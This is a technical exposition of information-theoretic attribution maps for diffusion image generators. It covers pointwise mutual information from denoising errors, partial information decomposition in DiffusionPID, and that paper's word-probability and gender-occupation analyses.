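The theorem describes an average over all signals, whereas an explanation usually concerns one picture. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, proved a version for a single $x$:

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,D_{KL}\big[p(z_\gamma|x)\,\|\,p(z_\gamma)\big] = \tfrac12\,\text{mmse}(x,\gamma).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the noisy versions of this picture with the noisy versions of all pictures. On the right, $\text{mmse}(x,\gamma)$ is the squared error that the best denoiser makes on this picture, averaged only over the noise.

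To get from there to the picture's probability, they introduce a reference dataset that consists of pure Gaussian static, with density $p_G$, and define

$$f(x,\gamma) = D_{KL}\big[p(z_\gamma|x)\,\|\,p_G(z_\gamma)\big] - D_{KL}\big[p(z_\gamma|x)\,\|\,p(z_\gamma)\big].$$

At γ = 0 there is no signal, both divergences are zero, and so is $f$. As γ grows without limit, $f$ approaches $\log p(x) - \log p_G(x)$. The rate of change of $f$ is half the difference between two denoising errors, one for a denoiser designed for static and one for a denoiser designed for real pictures. Integrating gives

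$$-\log p(x) = -\log p_G(x) - \tfrac12\int_0^\infty \big[\text{mmse}_G(x,\gamma) - \text{mmse}(x,\gamma)\big]\,d\gamma.$$

The better the picture denoiser does on $x$, compared with the static denoiser, the more probable $x$ is.

The last step rewrites this in terms of guesses at the noise, since that is what the network in Stable Diffusion produces. Write $\hat\epsilon$ for the best possible guess. An error in the image and the corresponding error in the noise differ only by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$, and $d\gamma = \gamma\,d\alpha$, so the factors of γ cancel. After simplifying the Gaussian terms,

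$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac12\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)\|^2\,d\alpha + \text{const}.$$

When an image is almost clean, the remaining noise is too faint to recover, so the error per position stays close to 1 and the area under the curve grows without limit. The constant is infinite with the opposite sign, and only the combination of the two is finite. This complicates calculating the probability itself, but not comparing two probabilities of the same image, because the constant cancels.

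Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg tested the formula on two existing models of CIFAR-10 and compared its estimates with the usual variational bounds. When they treated pixel values as continuous, the formula gave a lower, and therefore better, average negative log density for both models. The figure was −3.56 rather than −3.44 bits per pixel value for one model and −4.09 rather than −3.58 for the other. But the formula's exactness for ideal denoisers doesn't guarantee the best estimate from a real one. For whole-number pixel values, the usual bounds were better for both models until the researchers combined several denoisers.

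### What the prompt adds

Everything above also holds when the denoiser has a prompt $y$. Subtracting the prompted formula from the unprompted one removes the constant and gives the first of two estimates in Kong and colleagues, which they call the standard one:

$$i^s(x;y) = \log p(x|y) - \log p(x) = \tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|y)\|^2\Big]d\alpha.$$

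Pointwise mutual information measures how much a prompt reduces the denoising error, which is equivalent to how much more probable the prompt makes the picture. Its average over all pairs of pictures and prompts is the mutual information. The value for a single pair can be negative. For example, the prompt "a giraffe" should make a photograph of a hospital bed less probable and harder to denoise.

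Their other estimate omits the true noise and compares the two guesses directly:

$$i^o(x;y) = \tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|y)\|^2\,d\alpha.$$

A squared distance can't be negative, so neither can $i^o$.

The two formulas look as if they measure different things, and for a single picture they do. To see why their averages still agree, write $A = \epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)$ for the error without the prompt and $B = \epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|y)$ for the error with it. Then

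$$\|A\|^2 - \|B\|^2 = \|A-B\|^2 + 2B\cdot(A-B).$$

The left side is the term summed in $i^s$, and the first term on the right is the one summed in $i^o$, because the true noise cancels in $A-B$. So $i^s$ and $i^o$ have the same average if the last term averages to zero.

The last term averages to zero by the orthogonality principle. The prompted denoiser has the noisy picture and the prompt, which are enough to compute $A-B$. If its error $B$ tended to point the same way as $A-B$, correcting its estimate slightly in that direction would reduce its average error, which is impossible if it was already the best denoiser. But this average is over all the noise and all the pictures that go with a prompt, so the last term can still be large for one picture.

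### A Gaussian example

Let $x$ be a single number from a standard Gaussian, and let the "prompt" $y$ be a rough measurement of $x$ with a noise variance of 1/3. This measurement has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. It leaves $x$ with a variance of 0.25 and provides 0.69 nats on average, as in the channel example above. The denoising errors should give the same answer. In this case they have exact formulas, $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ without $y$ and $\gamma/(4+\gamma)$ with it:

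| α | Average error without $y$ | Average error with $y$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.033 | 0.086 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.649 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.932 | 0.050 |

At α = −4 the noisy value is nearly all noise, so guessing the noise is easy even without $y$. At α = 4 the noise is so faint that $y$ hardly helps. The measurement $y$ helps most in between. Treating each row as a strip of width 2 and halving the total area gives 0.68 nats, close to the exact value of 0.69. *MMG* (2025) estimates mutual information in general this way, as half the area between the two error curves.

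Now take one unlucky case. The true value is $x = 0$, but the measurement comes out at 4/3, which moves the best estimate of $x$ to 1. The remaining standard deviation is 0.5, so the estimate is wrong by two standard deviations. Before the measurement, the density at 0 was 0.399. Afterwards it is only 0.108, and the standard estimate is

$$i^s = \ln\frac{0.108}{0.399} = \tfrac12\ln 4 - 2 \approx -1.31 \text{ nats}.$$

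For the orthogonal estimate, the average squared difference between the two guesses has to be integrated over γ:

$$i^o = \tfrac12\int_0^\infty\left[\frac{16}{(4+\gamma)^2} + \frac{9\gamma}{(1+\gamma)^2(4+\gamma)^2}\right]d\gamma \approx 2 + 0.16 = 2.16 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap arises because $i^s$ compares the squared errors of the two guesses, while $i^o$ measures the squared distance between them. At α = 0, the squared error for this $x$ is 0.25 without the measurement and 0.68 with it, and subtracting the second from the first gives −0.43 for $i^s$. The squared distance between the guesses, used for $i^o$, is 0.73.

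If the true value had been 1, the best estimate of $x$ from the same measurement would have been exactly right. The standard estimate would have been 1.19 nats and the orthogonal estimate 0.66 nats. The orthogonal estimate is therefore more than three times as high when the measurement is misleading as when it points to the true value.

A bright region in an $i^o$ map means that the word changed the denoiser's guess there, but the change may have moved the guess away from the picture. A bright region therefore doesn't show that the word describes that part of the picture well. For explaining what a model does, $i^o$ is still arguably the more useful quantity, since the sampler follows the guess whether it is right or wrong.

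Kong and colleagues prefer $i^o$ mainly for practical reasons. The standard estimate contains extra noise terms and varies more from sample to sample, and the non-negative scores of $i^o$ are easier to draw as a heat map. Their figures of edited photographs use both measures. The colours show $i^o$ and the total printed on each map is $i^s$, so a brightly coloured map can have a negative total.

Calling $i^s$ and $i^o$ "information" also assumes the best possible denoiser, and no real network is that good. With a real network, $i^s$ is not exactly the change in log probability. The value of $i^o$ still measures how far the word moved this network's predictions, but its average is not guaranteed to equal the mutual information in nats.

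### One position and one word at a time

The squared length of a list of numbers is the sum of the squares of its entries. Both estimates therefore split into one score per position $j$. For the orthogonal one,

$$i^o_j(x;y) = \tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big(\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|y)\big)_j^2\Big]d\alpha, \qquad i^o(x;y) = \sum_j i^o_j(x;y).$$

Kong and colleagues add up the scores of the several channels at each position in Stable Diffusion's latent. The resulting heat map has a meaningful total, which DAAM scores lack.

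A position's score depends on the rest of the picture, because the denoiser uses the whole noisy picture to estimate each part. The score can therefore differ from the information the position would carry alone. Suppose two neighbouring positions always have the same value, the $x$ of the Gaussian example. Either alone would share 0.69 nats with $y$, but the formula gives each an average of 0.35 so that the total remains 0.69. For this reason, a large uniform area, such as a white sheet, could look dim in the map even if it is strongly related to the word.

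To score one word, Kong and colleagues split the prompt into the word $y_*$ and the rest of the caption $c$, such as "a person holding an ___". There are then two comparisons to make. The word's mutual information (MI) compares a denoiser that has no prompt with one that has only the word. Its conditional mutual information (CMI) compares a denoiser that has the rest of the caption with one that has the full caption:

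$$i^o_j(x;y_*|c) = \tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big(\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|c)-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|y_*,c)\big)_j^2\Big]d\alpha.$$

Strictly speaking, MI and CMI are averages over many pictures, and the maps show their pointwise versions, but the shorter names are convenient.

The two can differ a great deal. For "airplane" in the turboprop caption, only the MI map picked out the aircraft. The word alone helps the denoiser predict wings and a fuselage. But every turboprop in a photograph is an aeroplane or part of one, so a denoiser given "turboprop" can already predict them. "Turboprop" would still add something to "airplane", because many aeroplanes have no propellers.

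A word with low CMI can therefore still be relevant to the picture. If a caption contains both "sofa" and "couch", each could have a CMI near zero because the other provides the same information, but deleting both might remove the sofa.

The aeroplane was an exception among the nouns. In most of the examples that Kong and colleagues show, CMI highlights the object more strongly than MI does and the background less. A noun on its own also helps the denoiser with typical surroundings, and they point out that a vapour trail can identify an aeroplane. When the rest of the caption already describes the surroundings, CMI leaves them out. Both MI and CMI maps concentrate more than attention maps do on fine details, such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks. This is a drawback when a complete outline is needed, and CMI scored slightly lower than DAAM on outlining objects.

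The MI maps looked more sensible than the CMI maps for verbs, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and prepositions. Whole-image MI and CMI had a correlation of 0.89 for nouns but only 0.17 for these other words, most of which had a CMI close to zero. Kong and colleagues conclude that such words are largely redundant given the rest of the caption. That is plausible for "flying" in a caption about a kite, but less so for colours, since "a car" doesn't imply "red". Redundancy would be the only explanation if the denoiser were ideal, but Stable Diffusion may instead be making little use of the word when it appears in a full caption, and CMI doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

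### Computing the scores

The integrals run over every noise level from pure noise to a perfectly clean picture, so a computer has to approximate them. Kong and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw values of α at random from a distribution $q(\alpha)$ that favours the middle noise levels, and divide each result by $q(\alpha)$ to correct for having favoured them:

$$\int g(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim q}\left[\frac{g(\alpha)}{q(\alpha)}\right].$$

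Their $q$ is a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg had derived this choice from the error curve for Gaussian data. They set the distribution's centre and width from the variances of the data in different directions, and cut it off at four times its scale parameter on either side of the centre.

For the Gaussian example, the recipe gives a standard logistic distribution truncated to the range −4 to 4. A draw at α = 0 contributes half of 0.300 divided by a density of 0.259, which is 0.58. A draw at α = 2 contributes half of 0.232 divided by 0.109, which is 1.07. The average over many draws converges to 0.66 nats, about 5% below the true value because of the truncation. Kong and colleagues report that contributions at very high and very low α were close to zero for their images, so cutting them off had little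 effect.

The method requires no training and no backward pass through the network, but it takes much more computation than DAAM. With 100 noise levels, the number used for matching images to captions, and one noise sample per level, a CMI map for one word takes 200 runs of the denoiser. Maps for all the words in a ten-word caption take 1,100, because all ten maps share the 100 runs with the full caption. DAAM collects all its maps during the roughly 30 steps that generate the picture.

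The random draws also make the maps noisy. Kong and colleagues averaged 50 noise samples at each level to plot smooth error curves for ten example pictures. The curves for the orthogonal estimate were still visibly smoother than those for the standard one.

### The arguments against attention

Kong and colleagues give several reasons for preferring information to attention. One is that an information score needs only the denoiser's outputs, while reading attention weights requires access to the network's internals. Companies increasingly offer large models only through an interface, without that access.

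This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the user has to supply their own noisy latent and get back the model's raw noise prediction, with and without the word. An interface that only takes a prompt and returns a finished picture doesn't allow either. The method suits people who can run the model but don't want to depend on its internal layers.

They also object that attention ties a method to one network design. This objection has grown stronger since 2023, because diffusion transformers replaced the U-Net and DAAM's successors needed substitutes for cross-attention. The formula for $i^o$ has no terms for layers, so it applies to both a U-Net and a transformer. A related complaint is that researchers engineer attention methods for particular tasks such as segmentation, while the same information estimate can score a word at one position, a word over the whole picture, or an entire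 caption.

The most important argument for measuring information is that a high attention weight on a word doesn't show that the output depends on that word. The word's value vector may be close to zero, later layers may cancel its contribution, or the rest of the caption may already have led to the same prediction.

CMI compares the final guesses, after all of that has happened. If the guesses with and without "bed" were identical for every noisy input, a deterministic sampler starting from the same noise would take the same steps with either prompt and produce the same picture. Attention weights don't support this kind of argument.

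The guarantee holds only if the guesses are identical everywhere. A real estimate comes from noisy versions of a single picture, and a low score is not quite zero. Small effects could grow because generation repeats the denoising many times and guidance multiplies the difference between prompted and unprompted guesses. In tests on edited photographs, CMI predicted the size of the overall change better than attention did.

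A high score supports a weaker conclusion. It means that the word changes the model's predictions for this picture at some noise levels. But in a new generation, a change in the first steps can move everything else in the picture, so the bright region in the map may not be the part that ends up different.

### Newer image models and discrete data

The identity still applies to Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which mix image and noise along a straight line and predict a velocity, the noise minus the clean image. If $z_t$ is the mixture and $t$ is the weight of the noise, the implied guess at the clean image is $z_t$ minus $t$ times the predicted velocity. Two guesses from the same $z_t$ therefore differ by $t$ times the difference between their velocities, so the estimates need only rescaling.

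Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, use pointwise information as a training signal for diffusion models. They add a few trainable tokens to the text, totaling fewer than a million parameters, and keep the rest of the network fixed. Training lowers each picture's denoising error with its own caption relative to its error with other pictures' captions. Their objective only approximates the pointwise information, partly because they apply an extra exponential to the error to keep training stable.

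Training on a quantity related to information can evidently change how well pictures follow their prompts, although not always for the better. After such training, Stable Diffusion 3's score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, rose from 94.3 to 108.5, and the share of two-object prompts it handled correctly rose from 0.86 to 0.95. But its accuracy at counting objects fell from 0.56 to 0.29, and its FID worsened from 31.6 to 36.2.

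Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, ask when a feature enters the picture. Kong and colleagues add up the error reduction over all noise levels and keep the positions separate. Pan and colleagues add it up over the positions and keep the noise levels separate. They also introduce features one after another, so that each gets credit only for what the earlier ones don't already provide:

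$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,I(x_\alpha;y_k\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) = \tfrac12\,\big(\text{noise error without } y_k - \text{noise error with } y_k\big).$$

A test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows why the order of subtraction matters. Pan and colleagues split each image into bands from coarse to fine detail. Measuring each band by itself gave curves that overlapped heavily, because each measurement included information that the band shared with the others, as with the words in the turboprop example. When they instead measured what each band added to the coarser ones, the coarse bands peaked at high noise and the finer bands peaked at progressively lower noise.

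They then applied the method to ImageNet photographs with three features: the object's class, a mask of its shape, and the edges inside the mask. The order in which information about these features arrived depended on how the model represents images. In a model that works directly on pixels, information about the shape arrived before information about the class. In a model whose latent consists of features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, the class came first, then the shape, then the edges, with peaks at log SNRs of −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75. When they added the mask before the class, the class still came first, with its peak at −4.00 and the mask's at −3.25.

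Diffusion models therefore do not always determine what an object is before they determine where it is. But these curves are averages over many photographs, and the conditions are labels, masks and edges instead of words in a caption. Pan and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model again for each feature they added, whereas an ordinary text-to-image model already accepts prompts with or without a given word. A natural next step would be to plot a curve over α for the word "bed" in one picture, since the calculation already includes the integrand for a single picture.

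Text and DNA consist of symbols, and adding Gaussian noise to a symbol makes no obvious sense. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, use models that corrupt a sequence by replacing more and more of its symbols with a blank. The network learns ratios of probabilities between sequences that differ in one symbol. Let $r$ be such a ratio when the model has the other variable, for example the article that a summary belongs to, and let $s$ be the ratio when it doesn't. Rearranging their formula, each possible change of symbol contributes

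$$r\ln\frac{r}{s} - r + s,$$

weighted by how often the corruption process makes that change. The expression is zero when $r = s$ and positive otherwise, so it plays the role that the squared distance between two guesses plays in $i^o$. If the article doubles a ratio from 1 to 2, for instance, the contribution before weighting is 0.39.

A single network can supply both ratios, because blanking out the whole article turns it into a model of summaries alone. In synthetic tests with known answers, Foresti and colleagues report more accurate estimates than those from methods that first convert symbols into continuous vectors. They also use the estimates to compare text summaries and locate short functional patterns in DNA. Other recent work includes *ItDPDM* (2025), which builds a diffusion model on Poisson noise, and *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence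 Models* (2026).

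## The case for separating shared, unique and combined effects of words

The maps described so far score one word at a time, which makes it hard to see how words interact. Suppose a prompt contains both "bed" and "mattress", and the MI maps for the two words are bright on the same bed. Their brightness doesn't show whether the words give the denoiser the same information, so that the prompt needs only one of them, or different information. For example, "bed" could help with the frame and "mattress" with the padding, within the same patch of the latent.

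"Baseball bat" has the opposite problem. "Bat" alone could mean the animal, and "baseball" alone suggests a ball or a stadium. A wooden bat becomes the obvious choice only when the denoiser has both words. Neither word's MI includes this combined effect, and CMI mixes it with whatever the word contributes on its own.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to separate these effects. With two sources, PID splits the information they provide about a target into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, unique information ($U_1$ or $U_2$) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ is available only from both together. Exclusive-or is the classic example of synergy. If the target is whether two coins landed differently, one coin alone provides no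 information about it, but both together determine it.

For two words $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a picture $x$, the parts add up as follows:

$$I(y_1;x) = R + U_1, \qquad I(y_2;x) = R + U_2, \qquad I(y_1,y_2;x) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Subtracting the middle equation from the last gives the CMI of $y_1$ given $y_2$, which is $U_1 + S$. So MI combines redundant with unique information, and CMI combines unique with synergistic information. Even having both isn't enough, as two invented cases show:

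| | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ | MI of each word | CMI of each word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much shared, much combined | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Nothing shared or combined | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All the standard measurements are the same in both rows, although the words behave quite differently. An older measure, interaction information, subtracts the two single-word values from the joint value. This gives synergy minus redundancy, $S - R$, which is zero in both rows. As *Multivariate information measures* (2011) explains, a negative value implies more redundancy than synergy, but both can be present at once.

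### Competing definitions of redundancy

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so somebody has to define one of the parts before the others follow by subtraction. Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each possible outcome of the target, their measure takes whichever source provides less information about that outcome, and then averages over the outcomes:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_t p(t)\,\min_i\, I(T=t;\,A_i).$$

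In one of their examples, the target is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. One source reveals only whether it is 2, and the other reveals only whether it is 1. Each source alone provides 0.918 bits, and together they provide the full 1.585. According to $I_{\min}$, 0.585 bits are redundant, each source has 0.333 unique bits, and 0.333 bits are synergistic. The redundant part makes sense here because when the target is 0, for instance, either source alone narrows the three possibilities to two.

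The usual objection is that a minimum compares amounts of information and ignores their content. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, illustrate this with a target that is either 1 or 2. One source always shows the target's value while the other shows an uninformative 0, and each source is the informative one half of the time. The two sources never provide the same information at the same time, yet $I_{\min}$ and three later measures give half a bit of redundancy, half a bit of synergy and no unique information. Finn and Lizier argue that the only reasonable answer is half a bit of unique information from each source.

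They get that answer by decomposing each case separately and averaging afterwards. This creates a difficulty, because pointwise information can be negative, and overlap between a positive and a negative amount has no obvious meaning. Their solution is to write the information as a difference between two quantities that can't be negative. For a word and a picture,

$$i(y;x) = \underbrace{-\ln p(y)}_{\text{informative part}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(-\ln p(y|x)\big)}_{\text{misinformative part}}.$$

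The informative part is the word's surprisal, meaning how unexpected the word is before anyone sees the picture. The misinformative part is how unexpected it remains afterwards. A word whose surprisal drops from 8 nats to 5 provides 3 nats. Finn and Lizier call the two parts specificity and ambiguity, take the minimum over the sources for each part, and subtract:

$$r = \min_i\big[-\ln p(y_i)\big] - \min_i\big[-\ln p(y_i|x)\big].$$

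In the exclusive-or example, the two coins share 1 bit of specificity and 1 bit of ambiguity, which cancel and correctly leave 1 bit of synergy. The method also adds up redundancy consistently over several targets, unlike $I_{\min}$. In exchange, it allows negative parts. Finn and Lizier prove that parts can be negative even on average, and interpret negative redundancy as misinformation that the sources share.

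*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy the axioms of Williams and Beer, keep every part non-negative, and also obey the identity axiom. The identity axiom requires that when the target is a copy of both sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. The proof uses an example with three sources in which one part is −1 bit or lower.

In 2018 Finn and Lizier wrote that no measure of redundancy was generally accepted, and more have been proposed since. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites proposals based on common randomness, secret keys and the pooling of probability distributions, and *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) offers another. Different measures could therefore give different redundancy maps for the same picture, even with the same image model.

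### The formulas of DiffusionPID

*DiffusionPID* (Dewan, Zawar and colleagues, 2024) applies Finn and Lizier's version to image generators. The sources are two words or phrases from the prompt, and the target is one position in the latent. Kong and colleagues' method gives three amounts of information at each position: $i_1$ and $i_2$ for each source alone, and $i_{12}$ for both together.

Redundancy also requires the probability of each word before and after seeing the picture. By Bayes' rule, $-\ln p(y|x)$ equals $-\ln p(y)$ minus the information, so the only missing ingredient is the surprisal, $h = -\ln p(y)$. The decomposition is then

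$$r = \min(h_1,\,h_2) - \min(h_1 - i_1,\; h_2 - i_2),$$

$$u_1 = i_1 - r, \qquad u_2 = i_2 - r, \qquad s = i_{12} - r - u_1 - u_2.$$

An image generator produces images from words and doesn't estimate how probable a word is. Dewan and colleagues therefore take $p(y)$ from BERT, a language model trained partly to predict hidden words in sentences. They give BERT a blank with no surrounding words and use the probability it assigns to the word in question. A single blank holds one entry from BERT's vocabulary, and the paper doesn't explain how they score a phrase such as "hair dryer".

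They also define a conditional version, CPID, which takes account of the rest of the prompt, $c$. All the information terms become conditional, much as CMI extends MI, and BERT now estimates each word's probability given $c$:

$$r(y_1,y_2;x|c) = \min_i\big[-\ln p(y_i|c)\big] - \min_i\big[-\ln p(y_i|c) - i(y_i;x|c)\big].$$

The same subtractions as before give the unique and synergistic parts. CPID addresses a weakness of plain PID, which tests two words in isolation even when the generator received a whole sentence. But under CPID, a word's surprisal also depends on how easily BERT can predict it from the surrounding text.

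### How word probabilities change the result

Suppose word A provides 3 nats of information about the picture, word B provides 5, and together they provide 9. All three numbers come from the diffusion model. Now combine them with two sets of surprisals from the language model:

| | A has surprisal 8, B has 12 | A has surprisal 12, B has 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 3 | 5 |
| Unique to A | 0 | −2 |
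| Unique to B | 2 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 4 | 6 |

The smaller surprisal is 8 in both columns before seeing the picture. In the left column, the picture lowers the surprisals to 8 − 3 = 5 and 12 − 5 = 7. The smaller is now 5, so the redundancy is 8 − 5 = 3. In the right column, the surprisals fall to 12 − 3 = 9 and 8 − 5 = 3, so the redundancy is 8 − 3 = 5. This is more than the 3 that A provides in total, so A's unique part is 3 − 5 = −2. Every part except the total differs between the columns, although the diffusion model's evidence is the same.

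The general rule is simple. Call the more probable word "common" and the less probable one "rare", and let $g$ be the gap between their surprisals. The formula for redundancy then reduces to

$$r = \max(i_{\text{common}},\; i_{\text{rare}} - g).$$

The redundancy is therefore never less than the information from the more common word, so that word can never have positive unique information. If BERT assigns "bear" a higher probability than the word it is paired with, no region of any picture can be uniquely due to "bear".

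When the gap is larger than the difference in information, the whole decomposition turns into subtractions:

$$r = i_{\text{common}}, \quad u_{\text{common}} = 0, \quad u_{\text{rare}} = i_{\text{rare}} - i_{\text{common}}, \quad s = i_{12} - i_{\text{rare}}.$$

The redundancy map is now just the MI map of the more probable word, so the other word's information has no effect on it. We expect this to be normal at single positions. Suppose a word provides 40 nats about a picture, spread over a 64 by 64 latent. The average position gets 0.01 nats, and even a position with 50 times the average gets only about 0.5. If one word is twice as probable as the other, the gap in log probability is already 0.69 nats.

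The result also depends on whether the formula is applied to the whole picture or to each position separately. If the common word provides 20 nats in total, the rare word provides 40, and the gap is 2, the redundancy for the whole picture is 38. If the two words differ by no more than 2 nats at any position, the redundancies calculated for each position add up to only 20. The MI scores used in the calculation don't have this problem, since the scores for individual positions add up to the score for the whole picture.

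Finn and Lizier's scheme deliberately gives surprisal this role and permits negative parts. But in their examples, all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution of sources and targets, so changing how common a source is would change the situation under study. DiffusionPID, by contrast, combines an image model with a separate language model that does not take the picture as input and was trained on books and Wikipedia rather than image captions. A different language model could change the map without any change to the generator, which is awkward for a map meant to explain the generator.

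A simpler rule, taking the smaller of $i_1$ and $i_2$ as the redundancy, would avoid this. It gives 3 in both columns of the example and requires no language model, but it would bring back the original objection that two equal amounts of information needn't be the same information.

DiffusionPID also has a problem with signs. Its main text equates the standard pointwise estimate with the orthogonal one, but the derivation in the preprint's appendix averages over pictures and prompts, and the two estimates are equal only on average over these. Dewan and colleagues prefer the orthogonal form, which is never negative, so no word can count as misleading overall, even though information was split into two parts because words might be misleading.

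The code may handle word probabilities differently from the paper. Dewan and colleagues stated in their conference checklist that they had submitted the code with the paper and would release it publicly before the meeting in late 2024, but in July 2025 the *DiffusionPID* project page still listed the code as forthcoming. The printed formulas include no step to limit the effect of the surprisals, so anyone who reproduces a redundancy map should check whether it differs from the MI map of the more probable word.

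### Ambiguous words, synonyms and fused objects

All the main experiments use Stable Diffusion 2.1 and approximate the integral over noise levels with 50 random draws. Generating one picture and its maps takes about seven seconds on a single graphics card. Dewan and colleagues got most of the prompts by asking chatbots for sentences containing, for example, a pair of synonyms.

| Study | Prompts | What the paper reports |
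|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 242 | Chosen pictures, some with a score |
| Synonyms | 132 | Chosen pictures |
| Similar objects from COCO | 197 | Chosen pictures |
| Similar objects from WordNet | 798 | Chosen pictures |
| Gender and occupation | 376 | Scores for 9 of 188 occupations, and averages |
| Ethnicity and occupation | 752 | Scores for 8 of 188 occupations, and averages |

The supplement adds pictures for the first four studies but no totals, so readers can't tell how often the maps behave as described or whether they differ between the model's successes and failures.

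For "bat" in a sentence about a man swinging a baseball bat, the synergy is higher with "baseball" than with "he" or "swung". Dewan and colleagues conclude that "baseball" gives the model the context it needs to draw sports equipment instead of an animal. This conclusion is plausible, and the problem with surprisals doesn't weaken it much. "He" is presumably more common than "bat", so its synergy score is roughly what "he" adds to "bat", which is probably small.

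Similarly, "bowl" has high synergy with "ceramic" in one prompt and with "game" in another, and the model draws a suitable picture both times. But for a sentence about searching for a mole among coworkers, it wrongly draws the animal. Dewan and colleagues explain this error by the weak synergy map for "mole" and "coworker", but the map may only redescribe the error. If adding "coworker" hardly changes the denoiser's prediction, the synergy is low and the animal stays in the picture, but we still don't know why the word has so little effect.

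In the synonym study, redundancy should be high wherever a picture shows the object that both words refer to. The redundancy maps for "bed" and "mattress" and for "cube" and "cuboid" highlight the right object. But an MI map for "bed" alone would probably highlight the bed too, so the redundancy map may show nothing more than the MI map would. A useful control would pair "bed" with an unrelated word of similar probability, such as "lamp", and check that the redundancy on the bed disappears. The supplement's examples of synonyms also include loosely related pairs, such as "saw" and "tool", and "luggage" and "belongings".

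Dewan and colleagues compare their maps with MI, CMI and DAAM, and find that these older methods give only sparse regions for a pair of synonyms. Much of that sparseness comes from how Dewan and colleagues make the comparison. To get a shared region from two single-word maps, they keep only scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above each map's mean and then intersect the results. They estimate that this cutoff discards about 86.64% of the values, but that is the share of a bell curve within 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A cutoff on the high side alone discards about 93.3%, so at most 7% of a bell-shaped map would survive even before the intersection. The paper describes no such cutoff for the redundancy maps.

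Dewan and colleagues study similar objects to revisit the problem of missing objects, which Tang and colleagues had investigated with DAAM. For "sandwich" and "pizza", the model draws a single food, and for "elephant" and "cat", it draws a fused animal. In both images, redundancy is high on the object. The WordNet prompts show the same pattern for "chair" and "sofa". Dewan and colleagues infer that an object goes missing because the model confuses the two concepts.

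That would be a more informative diagnosis than overlapping attention, if it held up. But although DiffusionPID has almost 1,000 suitable prompts, it does not count the objects that appeared, unlike the study by Tang and colleagues. As with overlapping attention, the high redundancy could also be a result of the failure instead of its cause.

The uniqueness maps are perhaps the most appealing. For a picture that blends a hair dryer with a toothbrush, the map for "toothbrush" highlights the bristles. For a picture of a tennis ball, the map for "baseball" highlights the seam, which resembles a baseball's. If "toothbrush" is the rarer term, its map is probably its MI minus that of "hair dryer". This is a sensible way to find what distinguishes two concepts, but it doesn't require PID theory. It also works in only one direction, since the map for the more probable term is never positive.

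Judging by eye, Dewan and colleagues find that CPID localises slightly better than PID in two pictures from longer prompts. They don't test whether any of the parts predicts what the model will do, apart from some examples in which they delete a word and regenerate the picture. They also limit the method to pairs. Extending it would be laborious, because a full decomposition for three sources already has 18 parts.

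### Redundancy between gender and occupation

The bias studies are the only ones that provide numbers for a whole set of prompts. For each of 188 occupations, Dewan and colleagues generated a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, from prompts such as "Male Doctor" and "Female Doctor". They averaged the denoising terms over all positions, calculated the redundancy between the gender word and the occupation, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Some of their scores:

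| Occupation | Redundancy with "male" | Redundancy with "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Surgeon | 0.539 | 0.055 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The idea behind the study is reasonable. If the model already draws a man when given the word "doctor", "male" and "doctor" should provide some of the same information. Most of the published rows fit familiar stereotypes, and the difference for "doctor" is very large.

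However, each score seems to come from a single picture, since there is one prompt per combination and every picture uses the same random seed for its starting noise. An unusual pose or background in the picture of the female doctor could account for part of the difference. The paper has no error bars; according to its checklist, results of this kind don't require them. The rescaling also removes the natural zero, so one can't say that "doctor" is almost ten times as redundant with "male" as with "female".

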